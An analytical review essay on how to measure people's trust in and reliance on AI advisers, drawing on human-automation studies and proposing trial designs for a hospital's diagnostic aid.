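All these scores weight all errors equally. Suppose that in all 70 disagreements the AI reports a tumour and the doctor doesn't. Rejecting right advice then means missing a tumour, and accepting wrong advice means ordering an unnecessary second scan. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, group A's 9 missed tumours and 15 unnecessary scans give a weighted total of 105, while group B's 18 missed tumours and 6 unnecessary scans give 186. Group A does much better, although it discriminates less well.

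The result reverses if acting on the AI's report means risky surgery and the tumours grow so slowly that missing one does little harm. With the harm values swapped, group A's errors total 159 units and group B's total 78. RAIR, RSR and *d′* are the same in both situations.

Simple rules beat both groups here. When misses are the costly error, following the AI in every disagreement costs 25 units. When surgery is, ignoring it every time costs 45. In general, a doctor who cares only about total cost should act on a reported tumour when

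*probability of a tumour > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of a miss)*

If a missed finding is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a second scan is justified when the probability of disease is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A doctor who orders one at a probability of 15% is making the right decision, but the scan will usually find nothing, and a score based on outcomes will then count her as over-reliant. An evaluator can avoid this by agreeing with clinicians before the study how heavily to weigh each kind of error, and by reporting the weighted total of errors beside the other scores.

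### When there is no answer key

Raees and Papangelis point out that most of these metrics come from classification tasks, where each answer is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it. Chatbot users often ask for a draft, a plan or an opinion, then keep part of what they get. Evaluators can sometimes divide this output into pieces that are each right or wrong. If an AI summary of a patient's record contains 20 statements, three of them false, the hospital can count how many false ones the doctor leaves in and how many true ones she removes. This is a traditional score, and it doesn't account for facts that the summary omitted.

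Sometimes the correct answer arrives late or is available only for some cases. For example, a bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. If loan officers follow an AI's advice to refuse, the bank may never discover which refusals were mistakes, so its records will not show this kind of over-reliance.

Personal and moral questions may have no correct answer, in which case an evaluator can't score reliance on AI advice as right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and value-based reasons match their own to different degrees. It cites earlier findings that AI advice can sway moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent. An evaluator can still test whether people respond to the reasons, for example by giving some participants careful arguments for a choice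 and others a bare recommendation. If the advice sways both groups equally, the reasons probably weren't what persuaded them. Asking people a month later whether they still endorse the decision would give more evidence, although people also tend to defend choices they have made.

### Whether pairs do better than the better partner

Many studies bear on Schemmer and colleagues' pass mark. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

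Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice about it. Pairing reduced performance on decisions, while gains were significantly larger on tasks that involved creating content, though fewer experiments covered those tasks.

The comparison is slightly unfair to pairs, because taking the better of two measured results favours whichever was lucky. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current generation of models. Better AI could make the pass mark harder to reach on decisions, since the AI would more often be the stronger partner. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites several studies in which pairs outperformed the AI. It also notes that the usual reliance experiment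 restricts the final answer to either the person's or the AI's. Such an experiment could not credit a radiologist who compares her reading with the AI's and then requests a different view of the lung.

Newer evidence from medicine partly fits the pattern. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini combined six simulations with more than 300 clinicians. The clinicians read scans, heart traces or endoscopy images, saw advice from an AI that was usually about 80% accurate, and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points overall, although the abstract gives the gain as 2. In two of the six settings, it rose even though the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, so clinicians with AI advice were more accurate on average than either clinicians or the AI alone. One of those two settings involved only seven specialists and 12 X-rays.

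The clinicians' main fault was disuse. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In most settings, when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer more often than they changed it. Cabitza and colleagues calculated a single rate of appropriate reliance, which averaged 0.28, and suggest treating anything below 0.30 as poor.

That threshold is hard to justify because of how the rate treats agreement. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. When both are wrong, it counts only if she becomes less confident. If she was already right and fully confident, her confidence can't rise, so a case where the AI agrees can't count. In the 200-case example, perfect handling of every disagreement would give 70 out of 200, or 0.35, not counting any changes in confidence. Both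 groups would get 0.23. The rate therefore depends heavily on how often the person and the AI disagree, and a hospital that used it should first calculate the highest rate its own cases allow.

Encouraging doctors to follow the AI more may not correct disuse. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with 223 dermatologists, found an average relative AI reliance of 10% and self-reliance of 86%. If the second figure is RSR, the dermatologists gave up right answers for wrong advice (14%) at least as often as they gave up wrong answers for right advice (10%). More switching would then help only if the AI was right in most of their disagreements, and it would not help them recognise when the AI was wrong.

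## Comparing what people report with what they do

The hospital can check whether each doctor's trust rating agrees with the record of how often she followed the aid. If the two agreed closely, it could keep the questionnaire and drop the records, which take far more work to collect. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both and finds that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The paper uses "dependence" to mean reliance in the broad sense, which includes following a machine's advice as well as switching it on.

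### A weak correlation across people

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between questionnaire ratings of trust and observed dependence for an earlier version of the review. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. She gives their weighted average as 0.15, but as 0.13 in the discussion of the same chapter. The values she lists average about 0.15 unweighted and about 0.16 with more weight on larger samples, so the exact figure is uncertain but small on any calculation.

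A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If the hospital picked two doctors at random and guessed that the one with the higher trust rating followed the aid more often, it would be right about 55% of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Patton found a closer link between trust and monitoring, meaning how much people look at the automation or check its work. The average of four correlations was −0.14, so people who trusted the automation more monitored it slightly less. One of the four came from a 2012 study by Pak and colleagues, in which participants had to click to reveal more information. Patton argued that clicking takes much more effort than glancing and excluded that study. The average then became −0.31, which means trust accounted for about 10% of the variation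 in monitoring. She suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

Three correlations from two studies, one with 35 people and the other with six, are weak support for that conclusion. The study she left out also found a correlation in the opposite direction (0.35), so the stronger result depends on a judgement about what counts as monitoring. Her reason for excluding it is sensible, but a hospital that counted how often doctors opened the original scan would be measuring something closer to Pak's clicks than to glances.

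### Small samples, mixed measures and limited variation

The average correlation of 0.15 also has weaknesses, because it includes estimates from very small samples. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another correlation from the same paper, −0.16, is also based on six people.

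A paper by Chien and colleagues supplied five of the 25 correlations and about half of all the participants. Some of those people are probably counted twice, since three of the samples have 120 members each and the other two each have 360, the total of those three. Without that paper, the average correlation weighted by sample size falls to 0.10. Selective reporting may also have pushed the average up. Patton notes that Wiczorek and Meyer published a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance.

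The 25 correlations also cover different behaviours. Their simple averages are 0.21 for accepting a machine's silence or "all clear", 0.13 for acting on its alerts and 0.07 for switching it on. In studies by Huegli and colleagues, people who trusted the machine more were slightly more inclined to accept an all clear (0.13 to 0.20) but slightly less inclined to act on an alert (−0.03 to −0.22). Averaging the two would make trust look almost unrelated to either behaviour.

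The questionnaires also don't all measure the same attitude. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian scale with one by Chancey and colleagues and concluded that they measure two separate attitudes. One might predict dependence better than the other, and pooling results from the two scales would hide that.

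A correlation can look too weak when trust varies little within a sample. If everyone in an experiment uses the same machine for the same hour, their trust may differ much less than it would across a whole hospital. Suppose the correlation among all users is 0.30. In a sample whose trust ratings were only half as spread out, it would be about 0.16. Some studies in Patton's review may therefore have understated the relationship, but estimating by how much requires knowing how widely trust varies outside the laboratory.

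### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Errors of measurement weaken correlations too. A doctor who misreads an item gets a slightly wrong trust score, and one who happens to see ten easy scans gets a misleading record of dependence. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without such errors by using each measure's reliability, which here means how far people would keep the same relative positions if the measurement were repeated:

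*corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour)*

Patton did not make this correction. Suppose the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.94, which is plausible for a scale with many similar items, and the record of behaviour has a reliability of 0.5, which is a guess. The corrected correlation would be 0.15 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.5), or about 0.22. Trust would then account for about 5% of the variation in dependence instead of 2%.

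The conclusion does not depend heavily on this guess. To bring the corrected correlation up to 0.5, the behavioural record would need a reliability of about 0.1, meaning that nearly all the recorded differences between people were noise. Measurement error can explain part of the weak relationship, but probably not most of it. The correction also does not help a hospital predict behaviour from its own questionnaire, because its actual ratings and records contain the errors, so the relevant correlation is still 0.15.

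### Better machines raise both

The results differ when researchers compare machines instead of people. In the studies that Patton reviewed, making automation more reliable consistently raised both trust and dependence. Patton and Wickens add that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. If a better version of the aid raised the doctors' trust by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the hospital might expect them to follow it on only about 5% more of their scans. This estimate is rough because it depends on how one puts ratings and behaviour on a common scale.

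Both findings can hold at once. Suppose four doctors rate an aid 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 7, and follow it on 70%, 60%, 60% and 70% of scans. The correlation between rating and behaviour is zero. The hospital then installs a better aid, and every doctor's rating rises by one point, while the share of scans on which she follows the aid rises by 5 percentage points. The average rating has risen along with how often the doctors follow the aid, but doctors who give higher ratings still don't tend to follow it more than their colleagues do. Trust ratings are therefore better for comparing two versions of a product than for identifying which doctors need training.

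### Advisers who are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded both ratings and behaviour in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions alone, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

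The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. At the end, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong and how likely they would be to follow its recommendations in a real situation.

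The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students received no such feedback. The fourth experiment had 263 decision-makers recruited online, all of whom received feedback. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

| Adviser | Persuaded in the fifth conversation | How often wrong (1–7) | Likely to follow in real life (1–7) |
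|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: feedback** | | | |
| Helpful | 95% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Mixed | 80% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Unhelpful | 61% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| **Experiment 2: no feedback** | | | |
| Helpful | 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed | 88% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Unhelpful | 89% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| **Experiment 4: feedback** | | | |
| AI, helpful | 90% | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| AI, mixed | 55% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Human, helpful | 51% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
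| Human, mixed | 45% | 4.0 | 3.8 |

When participants received feedback, their ratings mostly matched their behaviour. Students in the first experiment gave the unhelpful adviser the worst ratings and followed it least. In the fourth experiment, a good record raised both the AI adviser's ratings and its success. Participants also rated AI advisers as more reliable than human ones, and across all five conversations they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human's.

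Without feedback, what people reported about the advisers did not match what they did. Students in the second experiment recognised that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, yet both advisers persuaded almost exactly the same share of students. The fourth experiment found a similar pattern with human advisers. Participants noticed that the helpful advisers made fewer errors, but a good record did not reliably change how often participants followed an adviser.

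The students seem to have noticed some of the adviser's errors without becoming clearly less willing to follow it. The errors they noticed may therefore have failed to lower their trust, rather than their trust failing to guide their reliance. Their estimates of how often the adviser was wrong measure perceived trustworthiness, while their stated willingness to follow it is closer to a measure of trust. In the second experiment, the difference in willingness (4.5 against 3.9) was not statistically significant.

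Their behaviour in the first four conversations supports this. When students without feedback disagreed with the adviser, the helpful adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53% of the time. So they resisted some false claims, especially when they had felt sure of their answer. But in the fifth conversation, they treated the adviser as if those disagreements had never happened. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

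Jones and colleagues also point to a gap in the first experiment, where students rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 but followed it 61% of the time. The gap is less striking than it looks, because the students made that choice on the fifth question, where they had felt very unsure. Their average confidence was 21%, and the researchers calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser was also right about half the time on that question, so switching was not obviously a mistake. The students rated the adviser after learning the fifth answer, so they knew more when they rated it than when they followed it.

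The third experiment removed two of these problems. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and every student it persuaded was over-relying. Half of the students had conversations as before, while the others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer.

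| | Persuaded by a helpful adviser | Persuaded by an unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The result again depended on feedback. With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record far more than the one with the bad record. Without it, they followed the two at rates that did not differ significantly (38% and 48%), although they rated the unhelpful adviser as less persuasive and more deceptive. The top row also shows that learning from feedback can lead to mistakes. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the adviser get four answers right let it talk them out of a correct answer to the fifth question.

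Hints contain no arguments, so they help separate reliance on the adviser from the effect of its arguments. Conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while hints persuaded 17%. Much of what looks like reliance on a chatbot may therefore be a response to the arguments it makes at the time. A rating of the chatbot as a source probably would not predict that response well.

Even students who noticed many errors could not tell what caused them. The unhelpful adviser had been instructed to mislead the students, but after the first experiment they rated this explanation (5.9) about as likely as the adviser being mistaken (5.7). An evaluator who asked only how accurate the adviser seemed would miss this confusion, which matters if a system's owner has reasons to steer its users.

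The experiments have limits. Most participants were students at one American university, nobody earned money for correct answers, and the five conversations took place in one sitting. The researchers had told the models to argue as persuasively as possible, even for false answers. Most importantly, they measured each attitude with a single question, and the question closest to trust was about future behaviour. The results compare groups, so they complement Patton's correlations between people but do not replicate them.

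### Using what one distrusts

People who distrust a machine may still use it every day. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each while the students compared human-written and AI-written explanations of electrical engineering. The students said AI made things up and was weak at mathematics, but that they relied on it heavily. One who called it "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

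The same students described the opposite gap with their teaching assistants. They trusted the assistants to know the subject and to understand where students struggle, but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on judgements about knowledge, while reliance depends on convenience, privacy and the risk of embarrassment.

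That explanation is believable, and it would mean that making AI more accurate, or warning students about its errors, might do little to change how much they use it. But eight interviews cannot show that trust and reliance are independent. The researchers also relied on what the students said about their ordinary use of AI instead of observing it, so the comparison is between two self-reports. Students may exaggerate their scepticism to an interviewer because it sounds responsible.

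Software developers show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, summarised a survey of more than 49,000 people in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). It reported that use of AI tools had risen while trust in their output had fallen. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 47.1% of respondents used such tools daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and only 3% trusted it highly.

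These percentages show less than the headlines suggest. 78.5% of people used the tools at least monthly and 46% distrusted them, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% did both. But daily users and people who distrusted the tools add up to only 93.1%, so possibly no daily user distrusted them. We would need a table of trust by frequency of use to know how many did.

The trend is uncertain as well. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general, and that the survey question changed in 2025 from whether developers use AI tools to how often. Reports of the fall in trust also differ: ADTmag gives a drop from 40% to 29%, while Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, gives one from 43% to 33%. Both show a decline of about ten points, but combining the earlier figure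 from one with the later figure from the other would misstate its size.

Using a tool that one distrusts can be reasonable if its mistakes are easy to catch. Suppose a developer needs 20 minutes to write a function by hand. An AI tool writes it at once and is right 60% of the time, and she needs two minutes to check the result. If she tries the tool first and writes the function herself whenever it fails, she spends an average of 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10 minutes. She could report that she distrusts the tool's accuracy and still halve her time by using it. If the errors were subtle and checking took 15 minutes, the average would rise to 23 minutes and she would be faster without the tool. The survey's respondents complained most about output that was almost right, which takes the longest to check.

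Frequency of use is a poor measure of reliance because it does not distinguish a developer who tests every line of a tool's code from one who pastes the code in unread, and only the second depends on the tool to be right.

### Why reports and behaviour differ

Self-confidence has some of the best evidence behind it. Muir found that people override a machine when they trust themselves more than the machine, and this can even reverse the link between trust and use. Suppose one operator rates her trust in a controller at 8 out of 10 and her confidence in her own skill at 9, while another rates them at 5 and 3. The first will tend to work by hand and the second to use the controller. In a group of people like these two, those with more trust would use the controller less.

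Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, which supplied three of the negative correlations in Patton's review, was also among the first to suggest that people's use of automation depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust. Patton then tested this in three experiments. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse and used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. She found the same relationship in the second, in which participants identified hostile ships. In the third, changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence influenced use. Jones and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people gave way less often when they had been more confident in their first answer.

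Patton cites a 1995 study by Riley in which people's confidence in themselves influenced their use of automation but did not accurately reflect their skill. Asking doctors how well they read scans would therefore help the hospital predict who will follow the aid, but their answers would not be a reliable way to decide who should follow it.

Workload is a more complicated explanation. A busy doctor may follow an aid she distrusts because she has no time to check it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators. Each spent four five-minute sessions doing four simulated flight tasks at once, and could hand any of them to automation set to be 70% or 90% reliable. After each session they filled in the Jian scale.

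The type of task predicted how much aviators used the automation, but their trust ratings and general tendency to trust technology did not. They chose to switch on automation for resource management in 59 of 68 sessions and for tracking a target in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for monitoring the system in 24. When the computer suggested automation, aviators rated their workload higher on average if they accepted (20.8) than if they did not (15.9).

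With 17 people, though, a correlation as weak as the one Patton found would almost certainly have gone undetected, so the result is compatible with a small effect of trust. Use did not differ between the 70% and 90% versions either. Five minutes on four tasks may have been too little time to notice the difference.

Other evidence on workload is mixed. Patton describes one experiment in which a heavier load raised trust and compliance but lowered reliance on the machine's silence, and another in which it changed neither trust nor reliance. In a third, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under a heavier load looked at the automation less and trusted it less. That result counts against using gaze to measure trust, because an evaluator who saw people looking away would have inferred that they trusted the automation more. Patton's own experiments suggest that the load people feel matters more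 than the load researchers set. In her second experiment, use of the automation differed only between the easiest and hardest of four levels of difficulty. In her third, it varied with how much work participants felt they were doing.

Missing feedback explains a different kind of gap. Jones and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this, because they assigned feedback at random in their third experiment. People who received no feedback had impressions of the adviser's errors but did not act on them. This probably applies to much ordinary use of chatbots, since people tend to ask about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad advice about a career or a diet may take years to appear. It applies less to developers, who can test a chatbot's code by running it.

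A further reason is that questionnaires often measure a general attitude, while the behaviour is a particular decision. In Kopka and colleagues' study, for example, the general propensity to trust technology barely predicted switching. Even a rating that matches a doctor's overall tendency well will predict a single decision badly, because so many other things affect that decision.

The observed correlation therefore depends on how many decisions are recorded for each person. If trust ratings correlate at 0.40 with doctors' underlying tendency to follow the aid, and a single decision measures that tendency with a reliability of 0.1, the ratings would correlate with one decision at only about 0.13. Averaging 50 decisions for each doctor would raise the reliability to about 0.85 and the correlation to about 0.37. Studies that record one or two choices per person will tend to find weak relationships,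 however strong the true relationship is. The correction for unreliable measurement addresses the same problem, but collecting more decisions is better than relying on the correction.

In McGrath and colleagues' studies, trust scores predicted people's stated intentions well. But people state their intentions without the workload, doubt or time pressure of the real decision, so they may act differently when they face it.

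### The case that trust still matters

Some researchers argue that trust plays a larger role. They say a machine's reliability affects how much people depend on it partly by changing how much they trust it. Patton cites three studies with this result, two of them by Chancey and colleagues.

Suppose, for example, that making the aid 10 percentage points more accurate leads doctors to follow it on an additional 10% of scans and raises their trust by half a point on a 7-point scale. Among doctors using equally accurate aids, those with one point more trust follow the aid on an additional 8% of scans. The researchers multiply 0.5 by 8 and conclude that trust accounts for 4 percentage points of the increase in how often doctors follow the aid. The other 6 have another cause, perhaps that the more accurate aid agrees more often with the doctors' own judgments.

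A result like this is compatible with a low correlation across people, because trust may be only one of many influences on what the doctors do. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, because researchers assign the machine's reliability at random, not the participants' trust. A more accurate aid might also make doctors doubt their own readings. If those doubts both raise their trust in the aid and lead them to follow it, the analysis will attribute the effect of the doubts to trust.

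Better evidence would come from changing what people believe about a machine without changing the machine. Patton mentions an experiment by Bowden and colleagues that did something close to this. They varied how reliable the automation seemed, not how reliable it was, and trust and dependence still rose together. That supports the idea that people's beliefs about a machine affect their behaviour, though it does not separate trust from perceived trustworthiness.

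In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust has this mediating role only when the operator faces a salient choice and depending on the machine involves some risk. If they are right, experiments in which nothing is at stake will underestimate the importance of trust. Jones and colleagues' participants, for example, lost nothing by following a bad adviser.

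This is the most serious reason to doubt that the correlation of 0.15 applies to a hospital, where a doctor can overrule the aid and a wrong choice may harm a patient. Researchers could test the proposal by giving people the same task with and without something to lose, and checking whether trust ratings predict behaviour better when people have something to lose. Until someone has done that for diagnostic aids, the hospital could correlate its own doctors' ratings with their decisions. It would need about 85 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and about 350 for a correlation of 0.15.

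## Testing design changes and monitoring trust in use

Suppose the hospital learns that its doctors accept too many of the aid's errors, and the vendor offers a new display panel that explains each answer. Doctors who try the panel say they trust the aid more. Their increased trust could be good or bad, so the hospital needs to run a trial before buying the panel and check afterwards whether any benefit lasts.

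### A trial of a new display

The hospital could randomly assign 30 radiologists to the old display or the new one. Each radiologist reads 50 past scans with known diagnoses, then rates their trust in the aid. The aid is right on 35 of the scans and wrong on 15. The table gives invented results.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
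| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 70% |

Doctors with the panel trust the aid more and accept more of its answers, but acceptance rises four times as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the panel would have looked like a success. Certification marks on AI products seem to have a similar effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites research in which such marks raised people's trust before they used a system and also made them less vigilant.

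Whether the panel causes more mistakes overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. In the trial, the aid is wrong on 30% of scans, and doctors end up with the wrong answer on 22% of scans with the old display and 24.5% with the new one. In ordinary use, the aid is wrong on only 8% of scans. At the same acceptance rates, doctors would be wrong on 13.2% of scans with the old display and 10.2% with the new one. The new display leads to fewer mistakes when the aid is wrong on less than 20% of scans, and more when it is wrong on more than 20%. The hospital should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, then recalculate doctors' total mistakes for the aid's expected error rate.

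Even at 8%, the panel may not be worth having. In 1,000 scans, it stops doctors from overruling 46 correct answers but leads them to accept 16 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as overruling a correct one, patients are better off with the old display.

Doctors who see the aid fail on three scans in ten may become warier than they are at work, and the trial would then underestimate how often they accept its errors. Using the real error rate would avoid this, but each doctor would have to read nearly 190 scans to see 15 errors. Feedback in the trial should also match what doctors get at work, since Jones and colleagues found that feedback affected whether people acted on an adviser's record.

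The hospital should name its main outcome before it sees any data. If it tested ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, it would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result from luck alone. The main outcome could be the share of wrong answers that doctors accept, with a limit on how many right answers they may start to reject.

That choice determines how many doctors are needed. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 93 decisions on wrong advice in each group, if the decisions are independent. But decisions by the same doctor resemble each other. If the correlation among each doctor's 15 decisions is a modest 0.1, each group needs about 223 decisions, or 15 doctors. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, but nearly all were lay people or crowd workers, so a study of 30 radiologists would provide better evidence about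 radiologists.

A third group could see a sham panel whose text looks like an explanation but is unrelated to the scan. If the sham raised trust and acceptance as much as the real panel, the real panel's content would not be what influenced the doctors. Someone other than the vendor should run the trial because vendors have an interest in raising trust as far as they can, as Razin and Alexander point out.

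### Explanations and cognitive forcing

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The invented panel has the same fault. According to Razin and Alexander's summary, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggested in the same year that this happens because people form a general impression of whether the AI is competent, rather than examining each explanation critically as designers assume. A fluent explanation can strengthen that impression as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

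An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, or the reverse. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that treats the correctness of the explanation as a separate dimension. A trial of the hospital's panel should therefore include some right answers with bad explanations, to see whether doctors reject them, and some wrong answers with explanations that expose the mistake.

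Raees and Papangelis count seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no explicit effect in the studies they reviewed. These counts don't measure how well design changes work, because several of the negative entries are circumstances, such as a difficult task or a poor first impression of the system, that no designer would introduce on purpose. Counting also gives a small study that missed a real effect as much weight as a large one that ruled it out. Still, the entries show a rough pattern, in which explanations by example or by feature, the two most common kinds, appear under "no effect", while second opinions and cognitive forcing appear under "positive".

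Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. A display might require the doctor to answer first, delay the aid's answer by a few seconds, or show it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like these reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that chose a display by asking doctors which they preferred would probably have rejected the one that most reduced over-reliance.

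People can reasonably dislike the extra effort. They weigh it against how serious a mistake would be, and Raees and Papangelis contrast checking an email to one's boss with judging the mood of a tweet. Suppose the aid makes 80 errors in 1,000 scans, and a forced pause adds 20 seconds to every scan and cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 50%. Doctors then spend about five and a half more hours and catch 16 more errors, or 21 minutes per additional error caught. If the pause applies only to the 200 portable scans, where 48 of the errors occur, and works equally well there, doctors spend 67 more minutes and catch about 10 more errors, or 7 minutes per additional error caught.

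Researchers can introduce cognitive forcing into a trial unintentionally. A judge-advisor design asks participants for their own answer before showing them the machine's, which is a cognitive forcing technique. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this kind of sequence. Their participants may have been more careful than people who see the machine's answer from the start, so the hospital should include at least one group that works exactly as its doctors normally do.

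### Displayed uncertainty

A display can also show the machine's confidence in each answer, but evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list one study of such displays, under "no effect", while *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites research in which showing uncertainty improved the calibration of trust or reduced over-reliance.

The quality of the numbers could partly explain the difference. In the earlier calibration example, 14 of the 33 errors in 100 answers had a stated confidence of 0.5. A doctor who checked only the 20 answers at that level could find all 14. If every answer had the same stated confidence, she could do no better than checking 20 at random, which would find about 7.

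Even accurate confidence scores can do harm if people stop checking the answers with high scores. Ten of the 33 errors had a stated confidence of 0.9. A trial should count accepted errors at each confidence level, since displaying the scores could reduce accepted errors at 0.5 but increase them at 0.9.

For language models, designers have also tried highlighting uncertain phrases, keeping a disclaimer in view and withholding direct answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports from earlier research that these changes can reduce over-reliance, though the effects vary between tasks and users. Withholding answers will stop some people from using correct ones as well as wrong ones, so under-reliance needs measuring too.

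### Warnings about health advice

Chatbots commonly carry a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The 2026 trial in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested whether fuller warnings have more effect. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recruited 540 adults in the United States, and excluded 40 who failed an attention check.

The comparison group of 116 people saw only the short disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Within each of these groups, some also read cards about how the models work, for example that they generate text by probability. Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, with answers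 from GPT-5.2.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Short disclaimer | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who read the cards trusted AI less than the average person who saw only the disclaimer. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. The cards on how models work had no clear additional effect (p = 0.07). The researchers had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use AI, but confidence fell very slightly, and the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

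The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people had a weaker preference for a language model over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. For emotional companionship, they preferred the model whether or not they had read the cards.

The researchers say the cards correct over-trust. Their evidence is that, in the comparison group, people who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought such people's trust closer to that of people who knew more. This suggests an improvement only if the better-informed people's trust was about right. The trial never gave participants right and wrong answers to accept or reject, so it can't show whether the cards improved reliance or only made people warier of every answer. The cards also presented one failure after another just before participants rated their trust, which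 would lower almost anyone's rating for a while.

It is also unclear whether higher confidence would have been good. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about AI were the most confident about when to use it, and some of them should have become less confident. Confidence did rise after the cards among people who scored well on AI knowledge, and it fell among people who dislike effortful thinking. The researchers report ten such comparisons. After a strict correction for that many tests, the result for AI knowledge (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but the result for effortful thinking (p = 0.019) would not.

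Many participants wrote that they should be cautious and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how, which suggests a practical weakness in the cards. A follow-up could compare these cards with a version that names a specific check, such as looking up a drug's dose on an official site. It should count how often people do the check when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

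### Override rates and audits

Once the aid is in daily use, nobody knows at the time which of its answers are right, but the hospital can still record how often doctors override it. If the override rate falls from 7% to 4% over six months, the aid may have improved, the doctors may have stopped checking, or the scans may include fewer difficult cases. The hospital can't tell which from the rate alone, though a sudden change is a good reason to investigate.

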